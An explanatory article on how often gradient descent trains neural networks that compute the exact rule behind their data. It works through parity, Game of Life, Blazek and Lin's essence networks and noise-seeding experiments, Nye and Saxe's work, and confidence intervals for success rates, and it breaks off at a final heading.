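# How often gradient descent finds networks that generalise perfectly

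## What would it mean for a network to have found the rule?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The examples often follow a rule, as a list of correct sums follows the rules of arithmetic. A network can match every example without computing that rule, and it may then fail on inputs outside the examples. Researchers disagree about how often gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the rule. Blazek and Lin, who built what they call essence neural networks without gradient descent, concluded that this outcome is improbable. Others have counted how often it happens, mostly on small tasks where they know the exact rule and can check a trained network against it.

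### How training works

A network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the products and apply a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training normally changes the weights but not the network's design, which is the number of units, their arrangement and their activation function.

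The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on the training data, for instance the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a program works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, and the program moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, write the step as

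w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/m) · Σ gᵢ(w(t))

where w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, m is the number of training examples, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i alone, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice programs usually estimate the average from a few examples at a time, and variants such as Adam adapt the step size for each weight. The name gradient descent covers these too.

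The formula needs starting weights, which programs choose at random. They often shuffle the examples too, and they generate all these random choices from one number, called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with quite different weights.

The goal of training is low error on new inputs as well as on the training data. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, study a setting where both errors can be defined exactly. A "teacher" network with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network trains on a limited number of them. The training error is the student's average squared error on those examples, and the generalisation error is its expected squared error on a fresh input from the same source. Gradient descent uses only the training error. When the teacher's labels contain noise, the training error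 can fall steadily while the generalisation error falls and then rises. Outside such idealised settings, researchers estimate the generalisation error by holding back some examples as a test set.

### A good test score is weaker evidence than it looks

A rule-like solution is a setting of the weights that makes the network compute the rule behind the data. Such a network generalises perfectly, meaning that its output is right on every input the rule covers, including kinds of input absent from training. An ordinary test set cannot establish this because it comes from the same source as the training data. A harder test uses a distribution shift, in which the test inputs differ in kind from the training inputs.

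The two tests can give very different results. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared their pretrained weights and, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and in the random batching of examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs where the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, and so did not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

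Arithmetic provides a cleaner case than English inference, for which nobody has an exact rule. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models with a single layer scored perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer sums, however wide the researchers made the models. They had therefore earned perfect scores on the ordinary test without learning the rule for addition.

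*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the word "underspecification" to mean that one training procedure can return many models with equally strong test scores but different behaviour in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that this happens because the training objective measures error only on data from the training source, which leaves performance elsewhere open. How much this matters in practice varies. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary data, excluding two datasets with small test groups. The paper suggests that using several training sources, and choosing between models with shifted data, may explain why the variation was small. But models that vary little under a shift may all be wrong in the same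 way, so a small spread does not show that any of them computes a rule.

### Sixteen inputs and sixty-four candidates

Four-bit inputs make the problem small enough to count, since there are only 2⁴ = 16 of them, from 0000 to 1111. Suppose the rule is the parity function, which outputs "yes" if the number of ones is odd and "no" otherwise. Suppose also that the training data consist of the ten inputs with one or two ones. The four with a single one are labelled "yes", and the six with two ones "no". The other six inputs are unseen: 0000, the four with three ones, and 1111.

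A function that fits the ten examples can give either output on each of the other six inputs, so 2⁶ = 64 functions fit, and only one of them is parity. All 64 score 100% on an ordinary test, which draws again from inputs with one or two ones. Testing three of the unseen inputs leaves 2³ = 8 possible functions, and only a test on all six rules out every function except parity.

Some of the 63 wrong functions are also easier to compute than the right one. No single unit with a yes/no threshold can compute parity, but one can compute "fewer than two ones" by checking whether the bits add up to less than 1.5. That function fits all ten examples but is wrong on five of the six unseen inputs.

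So the data cannot single out the rule. If training finds it, that is due to the network's design, its starting weights and the training method. Chatterjee and Zielinski give an example in which the effect of the last two can be worked out by hand. Their model is a weighted sum of six input features, trained on four examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share the sixth feature, which always equals the right answer. The weights could fit the data by relying on the four private features (memorising) or on the shared one (the rule). Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the shared weight four times as far as each private weight at every step, because all four examples push it the same way. The shared weight therefore ends at 0.8 and each private one at 0.2. On a fifth, held-out example, the right answer is −1 and the model's output is −0.8, which is close to the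 rule's answer and much closer than memorising would get, but not equal to it.

The starting weights matter just as much. The fifth feature is zero in all four training examples, so its weight doesn't affect the loss and training never changes it. If that weight had started at 2 instead of 0, the output on the held-out example would be −2.8. Advani and Saxe call the directions in which no learning occurs a frozen subspace, and show that the starting weights along these directions can affect generalisation however long training lasts.

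### Rare, rarely reached, or fragile

People who say that correct solutions are improbable may mean any of three things.

One claim is that correct solutions are rare, meaning that few of the weight settings that fit the training data compute the rule. This claim is about the space of weights, not the training method, and the evidence for it comes from counting or sampling settings that fit. (Under the volume hypothesis, by contrast, well-generalising weights fill most of that space.) A second claim is that training rarely reaches a correct solution, which only repeated training runs can establish. A third is that correct solutions are fragile, meaning that small changes to the weights destroy them. Testing this requires making such changes and checking what remains, with or without further training.

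A network with only two weights can fit its training data without computing the rule. Let each of its two inputs be +1 or −1, and let it output "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The rule is "yes if x₁ is +1". The training data contain only the two cases in which the inputs agree, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ > 0 fit. Of these, weights with w₁ > w₂ compute the rule, while those with w₂ > w₁ answer according to x₂ instead. If both weights are drawn from the same bell curve around zero, half of the settings that fit are correct.

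Gradient descent may still never reach a network that follows the rule. On both training examples the loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and the gap between them stays constant. A run that starts with w₁ larger ends at the rule, but a programmer who always starts with w₂ larger will have a success rate of zero. The size of the gap determines how fragile a correct network is. If w₁ exceeds w₂ by 0.01, adding 0.02 to w₂ makes the network wrong, and retraining on the same data will not repair it. If the gap is 5, the network stays correct after the same change.

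Gradient descent can also find the rule reliably when very few of the weights that fit the training data compute it. Suppose the same network must output a number, so that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must equal x₁ exactly. The weights that fit the training data now form the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and only the point (1, 0) on that line computes the rule. With a small enough learning rate, every run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) converges to that point.

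Real networks show similar splits. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells, each cell's next state depends only on the three-by-three block around it, which has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained networks whose outputs depend on exactly that block, using a million random boards. That many boards show every pattern many times, so every setting that fits them all computes the rule. In the minimal network, the smallest of this design that can compute the rule, training still found such a setting in only 3 of 64 runs.

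### How much 3 out of 64 can establish

To measure a success rate, researchers fix the network's design, the data and the training procedure, run training many times with different random seeds, and count the runs that end at a rule-like solution. Three successes in 64 runs give a measured rate of 4.7%, but the true rate, which an endless series of runs would settle on, could be much lower or higher. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. It is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

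The textbook formula takes the observed share p, the number of runs n, and z = 1.96, and gives p ± z√(p(1−p)/n). For 3 out of 64 it yields −0.5% to 9.9%, and a negative success rate is nonsense. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the formula is erratic in general and especially poor when the true rate lies near 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, find the same fault in tests of language models: in their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 trials captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. Both papers recommend the Wilson interval among their alternatives for small samples:

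[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 64 runs, this gives 1.6% to 12.9%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives 1.0% to 13.1%. "About one run in twenty" is a fair summary of the result, but rates of one in sixty and one in eight are also compatible with it. Estimating a rate near 5% to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 runs.

Zero successes also leave the true rate uncertain. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, trained the minimal ReLU network 16 times in a slightly different set-up, and no run succeeded. The textbook interval for this result is exactly 0%, with no width, while the Wilson interval extends to 19%. If the true rate were 4.7%, all 16 runs would fail nearly half the time, so the result does not contradict Springer and Kenyon's. Sixteen runs are still enough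 to detect a large difference. When Ahmed and Davis replaced ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation function, and kept the number of weights at 25, about 15 of 16 runs succeeded, giving a Wilson interval of 72% to 99%. A success rate applies to one combination of design, data and training method, not to gradient descent in general.

Many experiments use far fewer runs. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), which covers training small language models to imitate larger ones, uses three to six seeds per configuration. It acknowledges that these runs show that sudden failures occur but are too few to establish how often. Even three successes in three runs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, the lower limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

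The formulas assume independent runs, but Springer and Kenyon trained all networks of a given size on the same randomly generated boards, so their interval reflects chance variation in the starting weights but not in the data. What a published rate means also depends on how the paper defines success. Springer and Kenyon require perfect prediction from every starting board. Zhao and colleagues, in part of their analysis, count an addition model as successful if it gets more than 20% of the longer sums right, even though such a model may still be far from the rule.

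## Why did Blazek and Lin conclude that such solutions are improbable?

Blazek and Lin (2020) drew this conclusion in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, which presents an alternative to gradient descent. Their method produced networks that made no errors on test images quite unlike the training images, whereas networks of the same size trained by gradient descent made many. They then started gradient descent from slightly altered copies of their own successful networks, and even small alterations prevented a perfect result. The caption for this last experiment begins "Improbability of gradient descent training blindly generalizing networks", where blind generalisation means extrapolating from one distribution of inputs to a different one without further training.

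### Building a network out of comparisons

Blazek and Lin call their design an essence neural network, after the Aristotelian idea that defining a thing means stating what separates it from others of its kind. It usually has an input layer and three layers of units. Each unit adds a constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs and applies the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), to the total s. The output is close to 0 when s is very negative, 0.5 when s is zero, and close to 1 when s is large and positive.

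A program builds the network starting from the input side. It first sorts the training examples of each class (each possible answer) into clusters of similar examples, which the preprint calls subconcepts. In a network that tells fruit from vegetables, apples might form one subconcept and carrots another.

The program then creates the first layer by comparing pairs of subconcepts from different classes. For apples and carrots, it computes a linear support-vector machine, the flat boundary that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. The coefficients of that boundary become the weights of one unit, whose output measures whether an input is more like an apple or a carrot.

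Each unit in the next layer represents one subconcept. Its weights also come from support-vector machines, which separate that subconcept from those of the other classes, this time using the first layer's outputs as inputs. While computing these boundaries, the program prunes the first layer. It masks units with small weights and recomputes the boundary until the gap has narrowed too far or the errors have risen too much. Then it deletes every first-layer unit that no subconcept still uses. A last layer connects the subconcepts to the possible answers.

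Blazek and Lin also scale the weights by a constant called the multiplier, which makes the sigmoid's response steeper. For tasks with an exact rule, they set it "very large", so that every unit outputs 0 or 1, or 0.5 if its sum is exactly zero. They call such networks symbolic.

The method uses some gradient descent, although the abstract of the journal version, *Explainable neural networks that simulate reasoning* (Blazek and Lin, 2021), describes the algorithm as "non-gradient-based", and VentureBeat reported that essence networks use no gradient descent at all. According to the preprint, the researchers used gradient descent to refine the weights of the last layer when they wanted meaningful output probabilities, and to tune the multiplier of the subconcept layer. This is far easier than training a whole network, because the program has already determined what the earlier layers compare.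 For route-finding, they initially set the last layer's weights to 10 and its biases to −5 by hand.

### Fifty-six stripes

The simplest task shows how the construction produces a rule. A network must decide whether the shape in a 28 × 28 pixel image is horizontal or vertical. The training set contains 56 black images, each with a white stripe one pixel wide. The stripe fills a row in half of the images and a column in the other half.

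No single unit can separate even these training images, because it would have to give every row stripe a higher sum than every column stripe. But the 28 row stripes together cover each pixel once, and so do the 28 column stripes, so both sets of sums have the same total.

The essence network has 56 subconcepts, one for each training image, and 28 × 28 = 784 first-layer units, one for each pairing of a row with a column. Consider the unit for row 5 and column 9. Its two training images are both white where the lines cross, so they differ only in the other 27 pixels of the row and the other 27 of the column. The widest-gap boundary between two points lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. The unit therefore has equal positive weights on the 27 row pixels, equal negative weights on the 27 column pixels, and zeros elsewhere. If M is the multiplier, its sum is

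s = (M/27) × (white pixels in row 5 − white pixels in column 9)

So the unit compares how much white the row and the column contain. This agrees with the pseudocode Blazek and Lin wrote from the finished network, where the first layer makes this comparison for every pixel, the next layer combines the comparisons for each row and column, and the output depends on whether more rows or more columns seem filled.

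They tested the network on shapes it had never received. For each possible height and width of a non-square rectangle, they placed up to 50 rectangles at random in the image. They made a box image from each rectangle's outline and a line image from one of its two diagonals. The right answer is "horizontal" if the rectangle is wider than it is tall. They also reported results for short lines, the "diagonals" of rectangles only one pixel thick.

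### Ninety maps and twenty tables

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Blazek and Lin wanted their network to learn the greedy rule "go to the nearest unvisited city" from maps on which only one city remained unvisited. They did not expect it to solve the problem exactly. Each map consists of a marker for the current city and the 45 distances between ten cities. The remaining city lies at distance 0 from the current one, and every other distance is set to 10. Ten possible current cities and nine possible next ones make 90 training maps.

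These maps yield 3,645 pairs of examples with different answers, but after pruning the network has only 405 first-layer units. That number fits the pseudocode, in which 360 units (10 × 36) compare the distances from one city to two others and 45 compare two cities' markers.

A third task concerns decision trees, which classify an input by checking one feature at a time. The network receives a table with the correct output for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no features, and it must choose the feature to check next. Each of the 20 training tables needs a tree with only one check, because the output equals a single feature or its opposite. The test tables need much deeper trees.

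For every task, the researchers trained a network of the same size by gradient descent, using Adam. The networks had these results on the shifted tests:

| Test | Gradient descent | Essence network |
|---|---|---|
| Short lines | 7.3% error | 0% |
| Diagonal lines | 31.7% error | 0% |
| Box outlines | 32.8% error | 0% |
| Routes through ten cities, compared with the greedy rule | 2.04 units longer | 0.00 |
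| Decision trees, compared with a standard greedy algorithm | 0.794 nodes deeper | −0.001 |

Guessing would give an error of about 50% on the images, so gradient descent had learned something about orientation. But its routes were poor, even though the network was perfect on the training maps. The cities lay in a square with sides of length 1, so the average detour was about twice the length of a side.

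The essence networks had no such advantage on ordinary tests. On images of handwritten digits, gradient descent had an error rate of 1.62% and the essence method 2.73%. On a task about convex shapes, the rates were 7.06% and 6.93%. Both methods were perfect on a logic task, but its training set contained all 64 possible inputs, so it did not test generalisation.

### Changing the width and adding data

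A network of one particular size might fail for reasons unrelated to gradient descent in general, so Blazek and Lin varied the width of each layer from zero to twice that of the essence network (up to 1,568 and 112 units for the orientation task). They picked the size that performed best on the diagonals and boxes themselves, which favours gradient descent because somebody with only the 56 stripes could not have made that choice. They still found no network that generalised perfectly, and the search on routes brought no improvement either.

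Blazek and Lin trained few networks at each size. The methods appendix gives ten for orientation and five for routes, while the figure caption gives five for both. By the Wilson interval, the true success rate could be as high as 28% if all ten networks failed, or 43% if all five did. Failures at many sizes make a high rate unlikely, but they don't rule out a rate of, say, 10% at the best size. The search also changed only the widths, although the choice of activation function can matter more, as it did in Ahmed and Davis's Game of Life experiments.

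For routes, the researchers also moved 4,000 of the 5,000 test maps into the training set, but the routes from both kinds of network improved only slightly. This is some evidence that a shortage of realistic maps was not the only reason the gradient-trained network did poorly. The strength of this evidence depends on which answers were attached to the added maps, and the methods appendix does not specify them. If the answers were based on the shortest route instead of the greedy rule, the network was being trained on a different and much harder task.

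### Starting beside a perfect network

When training from random weights fails, the failure doesn't show whether gradient descent cannot get near a rule-like solution or moves away from one even when it starts close by. To test the second possibility, Blazek and Lin used noise-seeded initialisation, in which training starts from a known correct solution with random noise added to its weights. Nye and Saxe had tried a similar design two years earlier with other hand-built networks.

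The procedure had three steps:

1. Take an essence network that generalises perfectly and compute the mean size of the weights in each layer, ignoring their signs.
2. Add a random number from a bell curve to every weight and bias. At a noise level of 1%, the standard deviation of that curve is 1% of the layer's mean weight size.
3. Train the result by ordinary gradient descent for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data), then test it on the shifted inputs.

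They repeated this five times for each combination of noise level and number of epochs. Training no longer gave a perfect network for diagonals once the noise exceeded 1%, or for boxes once it exceeded 3%. For routes, no combination gave results as good as the original network's.

One strength of the design is that the starting network has the right size and structure, so a failure can't be blamed on a network too small to compute the rule. The thresholds mark the loss of a perfect score. The rules for generating the test images allow about 34,000 boxes, and a single wrong answer is enough to lose that score, so a network past a threshold may still classify nearly all of them correctly.

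Even if carried out flawlessly, the experiment would cover only the region around one solution. Reordering the 784 first-layer units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, and so does reordering the 56 subconcept units. The same rule therefore has 784! × 56! copies in the space of weights, not counting solutions of other kinds. Even if one copy has a small basin of attraction (the set of starting weights from which training ends at that solution), training from ordinary random weights could still reach another copy. The runs from random starts are better evidence of whether it does, although there were few of them.

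### Noise can do the damage without any training

The experiment adds noise to the networks and then trains them, so we can't attribute the result to gradient descent without knowing how the noisy networks performed before training. The text of the preprint does not give those figures. If 2% noise already causes errors on the diagonals, the result shows that the solution is fragile and that training failed to repair it, but not that training led the network away from the rule.

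The construction of the orientation network gives a reason to suspect the noise. Each first-layer unit compares the number of white pixels in one row with the number in one column. On a training image, the two counts always differ. With a white stripe in row 5, the counts are 28 against 1 for the unit for row 5 and column 9, and 0 against 1 for a unit for any other row. On test images, exact ties are common. For example, if the image is a box outline 10 pixels high and 14 wide, the count is 0 against 0 for the 18 × 14 = 252 units whose row and column both miss the box. It is 2 against 2 for the 8 × 12 = 96 units whose row and column both pass through the interior. So 348 of the 784 units should output exactly 0.5.

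Noise breaks these ties at random, and the size of its effect depends on the multiplier M. The mean weight size in this layer is M/392, so noise of 1% has a standard deviation of M/39,200 on each weight. The box has 44 white pixels, and the noise on their weights and the bias shifts the sum of a tied unit by about M/5,800. If M is 1,000, the shift is 0.17 and the output stays between roughly 0.46 and 0.54. If M is 100,000, the shift is 17 and most of the tied units will output something very close to 0 or 1. The preprint does not give the value of M for this network. The calculation also does not show whether the final answer changes, because that depends on how the later layers combine these units.

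Training is unlikely to restore the ties, because the training images have none. The first-layer outputs on the stripes hardly change at 1% noise, because the smallest sum on the stripes is M/27, more than 200 times the typical disturbance. The training data therefore contain no information about this damage, as in the earlier two-weight example.

### Large weights leave little gradient to follow

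The size of the weights causes a second difficulty, because it makes the gradients very small. The gradient for a first-layer weight includes the factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), the slope of the sigmoid at that unit's sum s. This slope is 0.25 at s = 0 but only about 0.00005 at s = 10. With M = 1,000, even the first-layer sum closest to 0 on the training images is about 37, where the slope is about 10⁻¹⁶. The gradient also includes the slope of the next subconcept unit, which is tiny too if that unit outputs nearly 0 or 1.

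Engineers call symbolic units "saturated". Blazek and Lin write that networks trained by gradient descent cannot have strictly symbolic units, because gradient descent needs outputs that vary smoothly. Yet in their noise-seeding experiment, they started gradient descent from the weights of a network with symbolic units.

Adam can partly compensate for small gradients. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a weight with consistently small gradients may still move by full-sized steps. But the researchers used Adam's default settings in the software library Keras, which add 10⁻⁷ to the divisor, so a gradient far below that value produces almost no movement. The default learning rate of 0.001 also limits each step to roughly that size. If M were 100,000, noise of 1% would typically shift each first-layer weight by about 2.6, and undoing the shift would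 take about 2,600 steps, all in the right direction.

Even when the earlier units are saturated, the weights of the last layer still receive a usable gradient whenever the network's output on a training image differs from the target, because that gradient doesn't contain the slopes of the earlier units. Training could therefore change the last layer while the earlier layers stay almost as they were after the noise was added. A fairer test would use a smaller multiplier, one small enough for the units to respond smoothly but large enough for the network to still compute the rule. It would also include a run without noise, to check whether gradient descent stays at the solution when it starts exactly there.

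### The route comparison includes an extra step

On routes, the essence network matched the greedy rule only with a procedure that Blazek and Lin add after training and call deliberation. If two answers have similar output probabilities (within a factor of ten for routes and a factor of two elsewhere), the program raises or lowers the biases of all the subconcept units together until one answer stands out.

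Ties arise on routes because the leading cities are harder to separate on the test maps than on the training maps. On a training map, the right city wins all eight comparisons with the other candidates, while each wrong city loses one and ties seven. On a full map with nine unvisited cities, the second-nearest city wins seven of its eight comparisons and the third-nearest wins six. Several cities can therefore pass a threshold that suits the training maps, and deliberation adjusts the threshold until only one passes.

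The preprint states that gradient-trained networks cannot deliberate, because nobody knows what their individual units stand for. It also reports that the noise-seeded networks could not reproduce the success of the deliberating essence network "with any amount of noise". If the seeded networks ran without deliberation, this result is to be expected, because the essence network would also have fallen short without it, even with no noise and no training. A proper comparison would use deliberation in both networks or in neither. The seeded networks could have used it in the first moments of training, when their units still had known meanings.

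### What the training examples leave open

The 56 stripes do not determine the right answer for a box. One rule that fits them all is "horizontal if some row is entirely white, otherwise vertical", which gives "vertical" for almost every box. Another is "horizontal if the fullest row contains more white than the fullest column", which classifies the boxes correctly. People may find the second rule more natural, but both fit every training image. Springer and Kenyon's Game of Life data, by contrast, do determine the right answer.

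The training maps are similarly incomplete. Every distance on them is either 0 or 10, so a network can fit all 90 maps by treating any distance below 5 as "near". On the test maps, no two unvisited cities are more than 1.42 apart, so such a network would treat them all as equally near and could not determine which to visit.

Blazek and Lin could reply that they wanted a method that extends the idea from stripes to boxes, as a person who sees the stripes does. Their comparison is good evidence that, on these tasks, support-vector machines between pairs of examples favour the intended rule and gradient descent, in the form they used, does not. It is much weaker evidence that gradient descent misses a rule when the data determine it. They also fitted some details to the task. They placed the next city at distance 0 to teach a rule that generalises, and in the route network they allowed each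 subconcept unit to use only the comparisons that involved its own subconcept. The gradient-trained network had the same training maps but not that restriction.

### Was it the first?

Blazek and Lin claim that theirs are, "to our knowledge", the first instances of blind generalisation by artificial neural networks. They contrast them with domain adaptation, in which the training data include at least some data from the new distribution. But researchers had already trained networks on short problems and tested them on longer ones without including any long examples in training. The Neural GPU of 2015, trained by gradient descent on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, could in its best runs add and multiply numbers of 2,000 digits.

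The claim is harder to defend under the preprint's definition, which requires extrapolation but not perfection. A network that classifies 92.7% of short lines correctly after gradient training on full stripes alone has extrapolated to some degree. The abstract of the journal version lists "out-of-distribution generalization" among the abilities of essence networks but does not claim that they are the first to achieve it. Neither that abstract nor the preprint's mentions the noise-seeding experiment or describes success by gradient descent as improbable.

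### Later work on essence networks

In *Deep Distilling*, a follow-up to this work, Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin (2021) convert a trained essence network into short computer code that computes the same function. They report that the method finds the true rules exactly where those rules are known. Such code is stronger evidence than a test score because a reader can check what it does on inputs of any size.

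A journal published this work in 2024, and UT Southwestern's *UTSW team’s new AI method may lead to ‘automated scientists’* (2024) describes some of the tests. One used cellular automata, grids whose cells change state according to fixed rules. After training on grids from only 16 of the 256 possible sets of rules, the method produced a single algorithm that was accurate for all 256. The orientation test now included zigzags, dotted lines and patterns with several lines. These results strengthen the case that essence networks can recover rules from a few well-chosen examples, but they do not measure how often gradient descent would recover the same rules.

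Independent discussion has focused on interpretability instead. Bakarji (2024), in *Distilling data into code*, a commentary in the same journal, presents the method as an answer to the difficulty of interpreting what neural networks learn. There appears to be no replication of the noise-seeding experiment and no published reply to it. The missing control, which is to add the noise and count the errors before training starts, would be easy to run because Blazek and Lin have released the weights of an essence network for the orientation task.

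## How close to a correct solution must training start?

Blazek and Lin's networks lost their perfect scores once the added noise exceeded 1% to 3%, but those networks had very large weights, which make the gradients small. In an earlier, similar test with a gentler activation function, Nye and Saxe (*Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, 2018) found that training returned to their hand-built solutions only from nearby starting weights. Later theoretical work on parity, one of the two functions they used, shows that training can also succeed from weights far from a solution, provided they have the right form.

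### Parity as a tree of small gates

A network can compute parity by combining bits two at a time. An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, outputting 1 if exactly one of them is 1. For eight bits, four gates combine neighbouring pairs, two more combine the four results, and a last gate combines the remaining two. A tree of gates like this needs n − 1 gates for n bits.

The following gate weights work with Nye and Saxe's activation function, a steepened sigmoid σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ˢ). Nye and Saxe do not list the weights of their own gates. The drawing repeats the two inputs only to keep the lines apart.

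```
x₁ ── +1 ──┐
           ├──► h₁ (bias −0.5) ── +1 ──┐
x₂ ── +1 ──┘                           │

├──► y (bias −0.5)
x₁ ── +1 ──┐                           │
           ├──► h₂ (bias −1.5) ── −1 ──┘
x₂ ── +1 ──┘
```

The unit h₁ detects that at least one input is 1, and h₂ detects that both are. The output unit y subtracts h₂ from h₁.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
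| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The small errors do not build up along the tree. A gate that receives 0.99 and 0.01 from the gates before it still outputs 0.99.

### Training from a damaged tree

Nye and Saxe took such a tree for 32 bits, added Gaussian noise to its weights, and trained it with Adam on 100,000 batches of 1,000 random inputs. When the noise was small, the error fell to zero. When it was larger, the test error stayed high. Trees for 16, 64 and 128 bits behaved similarly. They plot the results as a curve and don't give a threshold for the noise.

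A shortage of data cannot explain the failure at 16 bits. If training was equally long, each of the 65,536 possible inputs appeared about 1,500 times, and parity is the only function that fits them all. The network did not memorise its training data either. The test inputs came from the same source, so a high test error means that the network had not learned to fit the training data.

In a second experiment, Nye and Saxe fixed the pattern of connections. If a weight was zero in the hand-built solution, they kept it at zero, and they drew only the other weights at random. The basin of attraction widened, but training still failed from typical random starts.

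The gates drawn above may show why the pattern helps. In a 32-bit tree of these gates, neighbouring layers have 2,046 possible connections, but only 186 have nonzero weights. Adding noise to all 2,046 makes each first-layer unit respond to 32 bits instead of two. On a typical input, about 16 of the 32 bits are 1, compared with one of the correct two, so the noise disturbs the unit's sum about four times as much as noise on the two correct connections alone.

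The depth of the tree is another obstacle. With the weights above, a small change in one input of a gate changes its output by at most about 1/200 as much. In the 32-bit tree, a change in the output of a first-level gate passes through four more gates, which shrink it to less than a billionth of its size. Close to the solution, the gradient therefore gives almost no information about how to correct the early gates.

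This stability also makes the measured basin harder to interpret. A gate with slightly wrong weights still gives nearly the right output, so some of the noisy networks probably computed parity before training began. Like Blazek and Lin, Nye and Saxe do not report the error before training. They also do not state how many runs they made at each noise level.

### A Fourier test with unlimited data

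Nye and Saxe's other function was the discrete Fourier transform, which converts a list of n numbers, such as sound samples, into the strengths of n frequencies. A single layer can compute it with n² connections. The fast Fourier transform gives the same result in log₂ n stages, and each unit in a stage combines only two values. For n = 32, the fast version needs 5 × 32 × 2 = 320 connections instead of 1,024, if the weights may be complex numbers.

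The transform is linear, so Nye and Saxe used a network with no activation function, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The outputs of such a network on n inputs, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, determine its output on every other input. Feeding in those n inputs gave them the exact gradient of the expected error over all inputs, as if they had infinite training data. They added a penalty on the size of the weights to favour solutions with few connections.

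Setting the smallest weights to zero after training lowered the error in networks that had started near the hand-built solution, because those weights were only noise around a sparse solution. In networks that had started further away, removing any weights raised the error. The number of connections these networks needed also grew faster than n log n.

This result only suggests that training is unlikely to find one particular solution, and training could still learn the rule through a different one. According to Nye and Saxe, a deep linear network generally learns a dense solution when nothing encourages sparsity, but a dense network that computes the Fourier transform exactly still generalises perfectly. The parity experiment is more relevant here because its trained networks gave wrong answers.

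### Starting far away and still succeeding

*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) points out that gradient descent can "learn" parity if it starts from a network that already computes parity. So asking whether training can learn a single known function is meaningful only if we specify how the starting weights are chosen.

Their own demonstration failed when training started from ordinary random weights. They trained a network on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid, labelled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Yet somebody who knew that the label was the parity of some set of squares could find the set by solving linear equations, with little more than 169 images.

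Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, found starting weights that do work. They write each of the d bits as +1 or −1, so the full parity, which covers all the bits, is the product x₁x₂…x_d. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Consider one hidden unit with weights w, and let k be the number of positions where w and the input x differ. The unit's weighted sum is

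w·x = d − 2k

and the parity is

x₁x₂…x_d = (w₁w₂…w_d) · (−1)ᵏ

The sum determines k, and k determines the parity up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. Every hidden unit therefore encodes the parity before training starts, but the network outputs 0 on every input because its output weights start at zero.

The first step of training turns this into a correct network. It moves each output weight in proportion to the average of f(x) · ReLU(w·x), where f(x) is the right answer. That average equals (w₁w₂…w_d) · Δ, where Δ is the same for all units with the same bias. For d = 4 and no bias, w·x is 4 for one of the 16 inputs and 2 for four others, where f(x) has the opposite sign. ReLU outputs zero for the rest, so Δ = (4 − 4 × 2)/16 = −0.25. For larger d, Δ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d.

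After this step, the units' contributions favour the right answer on average. Abbe and colleagues prove that with roughly d⁴ hidden units, the network is right on all 2ᵈ inputs, except with a probability that is exponentially small in d. One step is enough with the exact average over all inputs. With batches of random inputs, the number of steps grows only as a power of d ("polynomial time"). The proof covers training only the output weights.

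The result still holds with a little noise on the hidden weights. Noise with standard deviation σ shifts a unit's sum by about σ√d, while the average contribution towards the right answer is of order 1/√d, so the noise stays smaller than that contribution if σ is below some constant divided by d. The formal guarantee for this case covers training of both layers with the hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the right sign by a set margin. This guarantee is slightly weaker than perfection, because training brings the error below any chosen level but takes longer the lower that level is.

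### Gradient alignment

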